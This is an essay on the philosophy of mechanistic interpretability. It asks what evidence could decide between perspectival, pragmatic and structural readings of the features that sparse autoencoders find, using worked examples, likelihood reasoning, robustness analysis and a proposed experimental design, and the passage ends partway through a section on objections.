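# What evidence could decide between perspectival, pragmatic and structural readings of neural network features

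## Features, the dictionaries that report them, and three readings of what they are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by finding its working parts. The usual candidates for those parts are features, which are units of the network's internal activity that correspond to something recognisable in the input, such as text in Arabic, a legal citation or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers now look for features mostly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small auxiliary networks that learn a list of features, or dictionary, from the activity of the network under study. Changing the dictionary's size, the training method or even the random starting point produces a different list. This has led to a dispute, partly empirical and partly philosophical, over what the features on any one list are.

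Full realists hold that a network has one true set of features and that a good method finds it. Instrumentalists, at the other extreme, hold that features are aids to calculation and describe nothing in the network. Three positions lie between these. On a perspectival reading, features are real, but only as described from a standpoint fixed by the method and its settings. On a pragmatic reading, researchers accept a feature because it serves a purpose, and no further fact settles which list of features is right. On a structural reading, the pattern of relations among features is all that is real, or all that anyone can know, and the individual features may be exchanged for others.

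Some of the trouble comes from researchers using "feature" for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four: single neurons, directions in a network's activity, the elements of an SAE's dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that "feature" sometimes means the internal item that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes the thing in the world that the item represents, its content. The dispute here is about vehicles. In this sense, a feature is a unit that a method reports inside a network, usually a direction with a strength on each input, whether or not the network itself has such a unit.

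### Why neurons were not enough

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation vector. A layer with 512 neurons gives a vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron. All the vectors a layer can produce make up its activation space, and a direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions.

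Most neurons in a neural network do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present at any moment, the small overlaps between their directions rarely cause problems.

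Neurons with several meanings can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. That neuron is a real component of the network by anyone's standard, but it is a poor unit of explanation. The same distinction between being physically present and being the right unit applies to directions.

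### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

An SAE takes in an activation vector, rewrites it as a short list of active features, and tries to rebuild the original vector from that list. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $f(x)$ is the sparse code, a list of $n$ strengths, where $n$ is the size of the dictionary. Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ works as a template for one feature, $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second half, the decoder, adds the active features back together:

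$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The unit vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed activation. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

With more features than neurons, an autoencoder could simply copy its input through and learn nothing. A sparsity term in the training loss prevents this:

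$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researcher chooses. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

As a side effect, the penalty lowers the reported strength of each feature. For an input that consists of one feature at true strength $a$, the loss at reported strength $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. So the reported strength is too low by $\lambda/2$, and a feature with true strength below $\lambda/2$ disappears from the code. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the general point that L1 autoencoders systematically understate how much of a feature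 is present.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and set the sparsity directly. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the main loss is just the reconstruction error. This removes the shrinkage but worsens another problem, in which a feature that stops making the top $k$ gets no further training signal and "dies". Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. This reduced the figure to 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million features and was trained on activations from GPT-4.

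A low loss is limited evidence about what is inside the network. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per input could rebuild every vector perfectly, by having a direction ready for each, and would be "structure-less". Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, makes a related point. If every English word is printed on its own sheet and each sheet is cut into ten columns, many columns will be interchangeable, and a stock of them can be used to put together a large number of words. The columns are parts of the printed words but not parts of what the words mean. Grindrod's target is a claim about meaning, but the caution also applies to vectors. Being able to rebuild a vector from pieces does not show that the pieces were units to begin with.

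So far, the dictionaries also rebuild the activations imperfectly, leaving something out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-feature autoencoder, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Bricken and colleagues had a different worry, that a powerful enough dictionary method might recover features the network has no means of reading. Finding the exact sparsest code for a vector is computationally hard, and the network certainly does not do it as it runs. They chose the SAE partly because its encoder resembles the network's own layers and should therefore be similarly limited. This choice makes most sense for someone who thinks there is a fact about which features the network can use.

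### Comparing features and intervening on them

A small example shows the operations on which the evidence depends. Take a layer with three neurons and the activation vector $x = (2, 11, 0)$, and ignore the offsets. Dictionary P has the directions $p_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $p_2 = (-0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Dictionary Q has $q_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $q_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. Both rebuild the vector exactly:

$$x = 10\,p_1 + 5\,p_2 = 2\,q_1 + 11\,q_2$$

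On this input the L1 penalty is lower for Q, whose feature strengths add up to 13, than for P, whose strengths add up to 15. On the input $(6, 8, 0)$ it is lower for P, which needs one feature at strength 10, while Q needs two that add up to 14. The dictionary that training produces therefore depends on which inputs are common. It also depends on the sparsity setting. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ reconstructs both inputs exactly with either dictionary, but with $k = 1$ only P reconstructs $(6, 8, 0)$ exactly.

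Researchers usually check whether two dictionaries such as P and Q contain the same features by taking the cosine of the angle between decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features come in no particular order, so they first have to decide which ones to compare. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure that matches the two lists one to one so that the average cosine is as high as possible. Here it pairs $p_1$ with $q_1$ and $p_2$ with $q_2$, at a cosine of 0.6 each; the other pairing gives 0.8 and −0.8, which average to zero. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared if matching by decoder directions and matching by encoder templates give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. P and Q share no features by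 this standard, because their paired decoder directions reach only 0.6.

A looser procedure pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Then $p_1$ is paired with $q_2$ at 0.8 and counts as matched, but $p_2$ is also paired with $q_2$, so two features share one counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that the two procedures seldom disagree on real dictionaries. The threshold is still a convention, and the reported percentage of shared features depends on it.

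P and Q do span the same subspace, which is the set of all vectors that a group of directions can produce together. Here, it is the plane of vectors whose third number is zero. A researcher who compares subspaces will report perfect agreement, while one who compares units will report none.

Interventions test what the features do. Ablation removes a feature's contribution from the activation vector, and the rest of the network then runs on what is left. Removing $p_2$ from $x$ leaves $(6, 8, 0)$, and removing $q_2$ leaves $(2, 0, 0)$, so the later layers receive quite different inputs and may well produce different outputs. Gao and colleagues used ablation to test feature quality, assuming that removing one good feature should change the predictions for only a few tokens.

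Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the output. For example, adding $5\,p_1$ to $x$ gives $(5, 15, 0)$. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in their model Claude and increased its strength until the model talked only about the bridge and described itself as the bridge. Grindrod, who recounts this case, adds that steering generally needs strengths the feature would not normally reach, and that it often makes a model produce nonsense or repeat one word. Successful steering shows that the network responds to a direction, but it does not by itself show that the direction is one of the network's own units, because moving the activations along $p_1$ also moves them along $q_1$ and $q_2$ together.

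### Full realism and instrumentalism

A full realist holds that at most one of P and Q lists the network's features, however well both rebuild its activity. A common definition implies something similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism, though it also calls the notion elusive.

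Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the fullest argument for realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from Hilary Putnam's no-miracles argument that the success of science in predicting new things would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true and the entities in them real. They first treat a network that predicts unseen data well as a theory, whose success would be miraculous unless its internal representations corresponded to something in the data and thus in the world. They then apply the argument to an interpretability researcher's explanation, which is a theory about the network. If the explanation predicts the activations layer after layer, and the activations behave under intervention as representations should, then it is probably close to what they call the ur-explanation, the ideal account of the network's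 behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features", understood as variables of the computation, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

The step to uniqueness looks weaker than the rest of the argument. Predictive success supports an explanation, but the argument doesn't rule out two very different dictionaries predicting equally well, and then both would have the same claim to be approximately true. A realist has to add that a finer test would eventually show that one predicts better. This kind of realism also doesn't support any existing dictionary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly decline to assume that features are linear directions of the sort an SAE finds, so one can believe in features and still doubt every dictionary produced so far.

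Instrumentalism comes from the anti-realist tradition in philosophy of science, which holds that theories are tools for prediction, not descriptions of what lies behind appearances. An instrumentalist about features treats P and Q as two conventions for describing the network. Asking which one is in the network would be like asking whether a distance is really in miles. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are "composed of features" in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They called themselves agnostic, but thought that finding similar features in separately trained models suggested that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

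### Perspectival: real from a standpoint

The perspectival reading comes from two books. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere took colour vision as his model. People with three kinds of cone in the eye and people with two see different colours on the same surface. Neither group is mistaken, but what each sees still depends on how the surface reflects light. Giere argued that scientific instruments and theories work the same way, in that a claim holds relative to a perspective but can still be wrong within it. Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) put more weight on plurality, on how communities with different models and methods together establish phenomena that none could have established alone.

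The perspectival reading of features applies the work of these two philosophers to neural networks, though neither was writing about network features. On this reading, there is a fact about which features a network has only once a standpoint is fixed. A standpoint consists of a method, a dictionary size, a level of sparsity and a body of data. Dictionary P may be correct from a standpoint with $k = 1$ and data full of inputs like $(6, 8, 0)$, and dictionary Q may be correct from another. The seed, which sets the random starting point of a training run, is not part of a standpoint because it carries no information about the network.

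Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept part of this, even though they are realists. They stress that explanations are theory-laden. Anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, and anyone who picks TopK has also assumed that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. They also endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that the measure of precision is itself a choice. They see no conflict with their realism, because they hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter but the thing explained does not. A perspectivist goes further and holds that the list of features also depends on the standpoint. The difference between the two positions is small, and not every experiment will distinguish them.

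### Pragmatic: accepted for what it does

Hasok Chang's *Realism for Realistic People* (2022) is a recent pragmatist account of science. For Chang, an entity is real to the extent that people can rely on it in activities that fit together and achieve their aims; he calls this operational coherence. He is not an instrumentalist, because he still calls entities real, and whether they meet his conditions depends on the world. A pragmatist about features likewise does not call them fictions. If ablating $p_2$ reliably removes some unwanted behaviour, the pragmatist accepts $p_2$ for that purpose. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ work better for another purpose, the pragmatist accepts them for that one, and thinks it makes no sense to ask which pair is correct apart from any purpose.

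The pragmatic reading has the clearest supporters among people who write about neural networks. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAE training runs on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that an SAE's features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not as a complete list of what the model truly uses. They did not set out to defend a philosophy of science, and their evidence supports the claim that the features are useful less well than the claim that the list is incomplete. Their experiments measured how far dictionaries overlap and how well short descriptions predict when a feature is active, but not whether the features help with any practical task.

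Williams and colleagues make a philosophical case against the assumption of a "One True Decomposition". They find this assumption in the field's talk of "true" features, in the hope of dividing networks along their natural boundaries, and in the habit of treating feature splitting (a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones) as a defect. They draw an analogy with the life sciences, where biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. A component that is simple at one level, such as a neuron that fires, has its own mechanism at the next level down, in ion channels that open and close. No level is the real one, and which level matters most depends largely on the researchers' aims. Likewise, one decomposition of a network may be best for controlling outputs, another for understanding how the model generalises, and a third for detecting deception.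 Williams and colleagues call this view explanatory pluralism, and propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention across different research contexts.

The biological comparison only partly supports the conclusion. Ion channels are parts of neurons, and the lower-level account explains the higher one, whereas P and Q divide the same layer at the same grain in two different ways. A realist can accept pluralism about levels and still insist that each level has one correct list of features. Williams and colleagues do mention cross-cutting models, which would cover P and Q, but all their worked examples are nested. Their standard is also stricter than the word "pragmatic" may suggest. It includes causal understanding, so a dictionary that is merely easy for humans to interpret would fail it.

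### Structural: the relations and not the units

Structural realism began as a response to a problem for the no-miracles argument. Many past theories predicted well, but their central entities later turned out not to exist. John Worrall answered in his 1989 article on structural realism that the mathematical structure of such theories usually carries over into later ones. His example was Fresnel's theory of light, whose equations for reflection and refraction passed into Maxwell's theory although its elastic ether did not. On Worrall's version, structure is all we can claim to know. James Ladyman has defended a stronger version, on which structure is all there fundamentally is and objects have no existence apart from their place in it.

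For features, the weaker claim would be that we can know how features relate to one another but not which units the network has. The stronger claim would be that there are no such units. On either claim, P and Q count as two notations for one thing. They span the same plane, the directions in each pair are at right angles, and a rotation turns one pair into the other. On the weaker claim, we can know only the plane and the relations that stay the same when one pair replaces the other. On the stronger claim, that is all the network has.

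In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised an early form of structuralism held by Bertrand Russell. He pointed out that it is nearly empty to claim only that some relations with a given structure hold among things, because any collection with enough members can be arranged to satisfy that claim. Anyone who defends a structural reading of features therefore has to specify the relations in advance. The candidates include cosines between directions, nearest neighbours, shared subspaces and patterns of joint activity, and two dictionaries may agree on one of these but differ on another.

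No author in the interpretability literature considered here states the structural reading of SAE features outright, so it too comes from philosophy of science. Grindrod comes closest. He defends holism about meaning, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. In a language model those relations appear as proximity, so two models with different activation spaces treat a word alike to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. He argues that SAE features can join this network as further nodes, because features with similar meanings also lie close together. Any two directions have a third between them, which he recognises could make the number of nodes infinite, but he replies that nobody should expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. His thesis is about what fixes meaning, though, and he could keep it whichever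 reading of features turned out to be right.

In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) looked for such positions in five machine-learning papers. Culcu classified none as structural realist, defined as holding that structures exist independently and science discovers them. Three were classified as structural idealist, meaning that they treat structures as human constructs that serve organisation and prediction. That view is closer to instrumentalism than to any of the three middle readings. One was classified as eliminative structuralist, holding that only structures exist and entities are mere nodes, which is close to what Ladyman defends. The sample is very small and includes no papers on sparse autoencoders. Culcu also coded the papers alone and chose them partly for being readable without specialist knowledge. The review therefore gives some reason to think that machine-learning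 researchers seldom put their commitments in these terms, but it supports little beyond that.

Someone can hold the middle readings together. They might be a structuralist about the plane that P and Q share, a perspectivist about which pair of directions a given method finds in it, and a pragmatist when choosing a pair to work with.

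## What each reading predicts, and when an observation tells them apart

Anyone who holds two or three of the middle readings at once needs no experiment to choose between them. Where the readings disagree, an observation helps decide between them only if it is more probable under one than under another. This idea is usually stated as the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking named in 1965 and the statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober later defended.

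### The law of likelihood

According to the law, an observation $O$ favours hypothesis $H_1$ over hypothesis $H_2$ if and only if

$$P(O \mid H_1) > P(O \mid H_2)$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and it measures how strongly the observation favours the first over the second. A ratio of 1 means the observation has no bearing on the choice. Royall suggested treating a ratio of 8 as fairly strong evidence and 32 as strong. The law of likelihood only compares hypotheses, so an observation can favour a hypothesis under which it was improbable if it was even less probable under the rival.

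Suppose a researcher trains one SAE with 4,000 features and another with 64,000, each from its own seed, and finds that more than half of the smaller dictionary's features have no match in the larger one. Here are three invented probabilities for that result:

- perspectival reading: 0.9, because the dictionaries differ in size and size is part of a standpoint;
- pragmatic reading: 0.9, because many decompositions may be serviceable and training could arrive at any of them;
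- structural reading: 0.9, because the units may be exchanged for others.

Every ratio among the three is 1, so someone who gave each reading a probability of one third beforehand should still do so afterwards. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because the ratios from independent experiments multiply, and the product is still 1. The result may count against full realism, on which so large a mismatch is less probable, but it doesn't help choose among the middle readings. Paulo and Belrose move from a 30% overlap to a "pragmatically useful decomposition", but a structuralist would have predicted a low overlap too.

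If the two dictionaries instead had the same size and differed only in seed, a perspectivist could no longer appeal to a difference in standpoint, so the first figure would have to fall, say to 0.3. The ratio between the structural and perspectival readings would then be 3. Only this experiment discriminates between those readings, although the two experiments look almost the same.

The numbers are invented because nobody can derive real ones. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, a critic of the law, notes in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that its defenders generally restrict it to simple statistical hypotheses, meaning ones that fix the probability of every outcome, and she calls such cases rather artificial. None of the readings is simple in this sense. Each is a family of more definite claims $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, and its likelihood is an average over the family:

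$$P(O \mid R) = \sum_i P(R_i \mid R)\, P(O \mid R_i)$$

The weights $P(R_i \mid R)$ express how plausible each version is if the reading is right, and they are a matter of judgement. But it is often clear which of two likelihoods is larger even when neither has a definite value. In a Durham University thesis on theories of evidence, Huang argues that the law is the right tool for such poorly specified settings and applies it to historical linguistics, where scholars reconstruct the sounds of lost languages and can compare likelihoods only imprecisely. Likelihoods in the dispute over features are similarly imprecise, so the predictions below are rankings rather than numbers.

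### Deriving the predictions

If a reading entails an observation, the opposite observation refutes the reading. Almost all the evidence about features fits a reading without being entailed by it, because no reading entails much by itself. Full realism holds that a network has one true list of features, but this doesn't entail that SAEs find that list. If two SAEs find different features, that refutes only the combination of full realism and the assumption that SAEs find the true list. The middle readings also need an assumption about how good the methods are before they predict anything.

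The **structural reading** holds that the relations among features are what is real, so decompositions that describe the network equally well should agree on those relations. Once a structuralist has specified the relations, the reading nearly entails this agreement, and two equally good dictionaries that disagreed about them would refute that version of it. The result that fits the reading best is that the units change between decompositions while the relations persist. The reading is also compatible with the units staying the same, since their relations would then stay the same too. The weaker version of structuralism (structure is all we can know) and the stronger one (structure is all there is) predict the same observations, so no experiment of this kind could separate them.

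On the perspectival reading, the correct list of features depends on the standpoint, so disagreement between dictionaries should follow the settings that make up a standpoint. Disagreement that comes from the seed alone is hard for this reading to explain, because two runs that differ only in seed share a standpoint. A perspectivist can reply that each run finds only part of the correct list. If so, pooling more and more such runs should eventually stop turning up new features.

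Perspectivists also expect to be able to translate between standpoints, because the descriptions are all of one network. This prediction is too weak as it stands, since some translation nearly always exists. Anyone can take the code from one dictionary, rebuild the activation vector, and run the other dictionary's encoder on the result. For the small dictionaries P and Q introduced earlier, one fixed rule works for every vector in their shared plane. For example, strengths of 10 and 5 in P become $0.6 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 5 = 2$ and $0.8 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 11$ in Q. Real dictionaries have far more features than dimensions, and their encoders set weak features to zero, so in general no such fixed rule works. To make a prediction that could fail, a perspectivist has to predict that each feature in one dictionary corresponds to a few features in the other, by a rule fitted on some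 inputs and checked on new ones.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give an example that seems to support perspectivism but that full realism can also accept. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Likewise, what an interpreter can find out about a network depends on the interactions available. The paper treats identifiability, the property of being determined by the evidence, as a matter of what an investigator can recover invariantly, not of what entities exist. The example is compatible with full realism because the filings differed all along and the magnet only revealed the difference. The effect of further evidence would separate the two positions. Full realism predicts that new kinds of test should narrow the surviving decompositions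 towards one, whereas under perspectivism, testing from different standpoints should settle on different lists of features, each stable under further testing from its own standpoint.

On the **pragmatic** reading, only service to a purpose makes a decomposition right, so the best decomposition should change with the purpose. A reversal, in which one dictionary beats another at one task and loses to it at a second, would be much stronger evidence for this reading than a tie. Joshi and colleagues point out that different tasks need different amounts of identification. To sort inputs into two classes with a flat boundary, a representation has to be right only up to an affine transformation (any invertible linear mixing plus a shift), so P and Q would do equally well. Steering may need only the correct group of dimensions for a concept, with any mixing inside the group. Editing a single piece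 of knowledge needs the individual elements, up to their order and scale. A representation that got the individual elements right would work for all three tasks, so a full realist can explain why many dictionaries tie at classification. A reversal at tasks that need individual elements would be harder for the realist to explain.

Pragmatism about features also differs from pragmatism about research strategy. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should judge progress by results on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it reflects structure that matters beyond the proxy. Both sides can agree that a method has failed if it works only on the data used to develop it. A pragmatist about features therefore needs reversals that persist on fresh data, since otherwise they might just reflect overfitting.

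**Full realism.** The best evidence for full realism would be finding the same units whatever the seed, size, sparsity, method and data, even where the relations among them allowed for others. The pairs P and Q span the same plane with the same right angles, so these relations give no reason to prefer either pair. If every method still arrived at P, a structuralist and a perspectivist would both have to explain why. A pragmatist could accept that result without difficulty, unless P also turned out best for purposes that nobody had in mind when training the dictionaries. Both results are needed to favour full realism over all three rivals.

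The table lists these predictions, assuming the methods work reasonably well. "Open" means the reading fits the observation and its absence about equally well.

| Observation | Full realism | Perspectival | Pragmatic | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same units recur under every setting, even where their relations would permit others | likely | unlikely | open | unlikely |
| One dictionary is best for every purpose, including unforeseen ones | likely | open | unlikely | open |
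| Units change with the seed alone, and relations named in advance persist | unlikely | unlikely | open | likely |
| Units and named relations both change with the seed alone | unlikely | unlikely | open | unlikely |
| Units change with the settings but hardly with the seed, and a short rule translates between them | unlikely | likely | open | open |
| Units change with the settings, and no short rule translates between them | unlikely | unlikely | open | open |
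| Features go on splitting as the dictionary grows, at every size tried | unlikely | likely | open | open |
| The best dictionary changes with the purpose, on fresh data too | unlikely | open | likely | open |

A full realist could accept splitting that stopped at some size, since the narrow features might then be the true ones.

The pragmatic column contains almost no definite predictions. Experiments that only compare dictionaries with one another can therefore give the pragmatic reading little direct support, though a result does make it more credible relative to any rival reading that made that result unlikely. The results that could count against the pragmatic reading come from practical tasks.

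### When agreement between methods is evidence

Several rows of the table depend on whether different methods agree. Scientists generally trust a result more when different methods produce it, and philosophers call the study of such agreement robustness analysis. A common justification for this trust, due to William Wimsatt, assumes that the methods fail independently. If three methods each have a 0.2 probability of misleading us, the probability that all three do is only $0.2^3 = 0.008$.

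Interpretability methods don't fail independently. For example, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and SAEs trained with TopK both assume that features are sparse and linear, so if that assumption is wrong, both will go wrong. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) shows that the same was true of the best historical cases. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one plant jiggling in water. He then saw the same motion in the pollen of other plants, and later in powdered minerals. These experiments shared most of their set-up, so a fault in one would probably have affected the rest. Even so, Jean Perrin later used them as part of his case that movements within the fluid caused the motion.

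On Schupbach's account, each experiment added evidence because it could have ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Experiments with other plants' pollen tested whether the motion came from the unusual shape of the original grains, and experiments with minerals tested whether it came from a vital force in organic matter. A new method adds evidence for a hypothesis $H$ against a rival $H'$ if $H$ makes agreement with the earlier results nearly certain and $H'$ makes disagreement nearly certain.

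A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Say that after the earlier results $H$ has a probability of 0.4, its rival $H'$ has 0.4, and all other explanations together have 0.2. A new method then agrees with the old ones. $H$ predicted the agreement, $H'$ excluded it, and the other explanations gave it an even chance. The probability of $H$ doubles:

$$\frac{0.4 \times 1}{0.4 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

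If $H'$ had also predicted the agreement, the middle term would be 0.4 and the probability of $H$ would rise only to about 0.44. In Schupbach's general treatment, the gain depends on how plausible the eliminated rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results.

A feature that an SAE reports could be an artefact in several ways. If two runs with different seeds both find it, it is less likely to be an accident of the starting point, but it could still be a product of the sparsity penalty, which was the same in both runs. Running twenty more seeds would only repeat the same test. Finding the feature at other sparsity levels is evidence that it doesn't depend on one particular level, and finding it with a method that doesn't assume sparsity would be evidence that it doesn't depend on sparsity at all. Even if the feature passes all these tests, the network might have no linear features,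 and the methods might agree only because they all look for directions.

Robustness analysis also raises a problem for perspectivism. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-shaped structure that biologists named the mesosome. When it turned out to depend on how they had prepared the sample, they concluded that it was an artefact, not that it was real from the standpoint of one preparation. A perspectivist has to explain why a feature that appears at only one dictionary size isn't an artefact too. The most promising answer is to require that the feature pass tests other than the one that produced it. Researchers should be able to predict the effect of ablating the feature and to say what replaces it at other dictionary sizes. A feature that failed both tests would look like an artefact.

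*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) accepts that Schupbach's account fits Brownian motion but denies that it extends to much of the agreement between models. If several epidemiological models forecast that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the intervention's real effectiveness doesn't by itself explain their agreement. The explanation must also include that each model is adequate for detecting whether the intervention works, just as a reading on a set of scales reflects someone's weight only if the scales work. Harris concludes that the account cannot apply where the models make incompatible assumptions about their target.

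Dictionaries fall between experiments and models. They resemble measurements because researchers fit them to a network's real activations. This weakens an objection by Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who called agreement between models a nonempirical form of confirmation (Michael Weisberg replied to them in *Robustness Analysis*, 2006). But like models, dictionaries also embody assumptions. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$ and one with $k = 64$ differ on how many features are active at once, so at most one can be exactly right. Anyone who infers from their agreement that the network has a feature is assuming that both are adequate for detecting it, even though at least one embodies a false assumption. Their adequacy needs separate evidence, such as a test on networks whose features the researchers planted.

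### An experiment that divides disagreement by source

Most comparisons change only one or two things, so the disagreement they find could have several sources. The most informative design would vary all the factors in combination. A research group could train a dictionary for every combination of five seeds, three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and two bodies of training data, which makes $5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 90$ dictionaries for one layer of one network. Scoring each dictionary on six practical tasks would vary the purpose as well and give 540 scores.

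The 90 dictionaries include 180 pairs that differ only in seed, and the average disagreement within these pairs provides a baseline. The group would compare it with the disagreement between dictionaries that also differ in size, sparsity or data. The baseline is essential for size, because dictionaries of different sizes have weight matrices of different shapes and cannot start from the same weights. Suppose 40% of features lack a match between runs that differ only in seed, and 45% of the smaller dictionary's features lack one when size differs as well. Size then adds only 5 points, which counts against the perspectival reading. If the figures are instead 5% and 45%, size adds 40 points, and disagreement depends on the standpoint, as the perspectivist predicted.

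To test the structural reading, the group would run the same analysis twice on the same dictionaries. The first run would measure agreement by matched units, and the second by a relation named in advance, such as the nearest neighbours of each input. A structuralist predicts high baseline disagreement on units and low baseline disagreement on the relation. A full realist predicts little disagreement on either measure, whatever the source.

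A pragmatist predicts that the ranking of dictionaries by score will change from task to task. Differences in task difficulty or in overall dictionary quality don't support pragmatism. For example, if dictionary A scores 80 and 60 on two tasks and B scores 70 and 50, the second task is harder, but A leads by 10 points on both. If B instead scores 70 on both, A leads by 10 points on the first task and trails by 10 on the second, which is the reversal a pragmatist predicts.

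Two complications would remain even in this design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes four ways an explanation of a network can fail. The first is estimation error, which includes variation across seeds, datasets and settings, as well as statistical mistakes such as failing to correct for multiple comparisons. The second is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what a researcher measured and what the researcher claims.

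It matters whether disagreement between seeds comes from estimation error or non-identifiability. Estimation error should shrink as the SAEs train longer on more data, so a full realist or a perspectivist can wait for the disagreement to shrink. Non-identifiability should persist, with the runs reaching equally low losses with different features. The experiment should therefore also vary the amount of training, although this multiplies the compute required.

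Misspecification complicates reversals in a similar way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions $q$ about a network $\mathfrak{C}$, and defines its expected error as

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\mu$ describes how often each question arises. A purpose amounts to a choice of $\mu$. If some permitted explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can eliminate its competitors but cannot make one of them win instead. If all the explanations are imperfect, as present dictionaries are, the winner may change with $\mu$ because each makes its errors in a different place. A full realist can therefore attribute a reversal to bad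 dictionaries. This defence becomes less plausible if reversals persist as reconstruction improves, so the experiment should also measure how well each dictionary reconstructs the activations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a combination of views. It argues that no single explanation of a network is correct independent of purpose, but that finding the best explanation is an objective problem once someone has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error. It adds that a realist who seeks the one true algorithm can also accept this framework, because they need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

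### Objections to testing the readings at all

Some philosophers would reject this exercise because they think stances of this kind make no predictions. Arthur Fine argued in the 1980s that realists and anti-realists both accept the results of science in the ordinary way, and that each then adds something science doesn't need. Realists add an insistence that the things science describes are really there. By the same reasoning, researchers might agree about everything that happens when they ablate a feature and differ only over whether the feature is really there.

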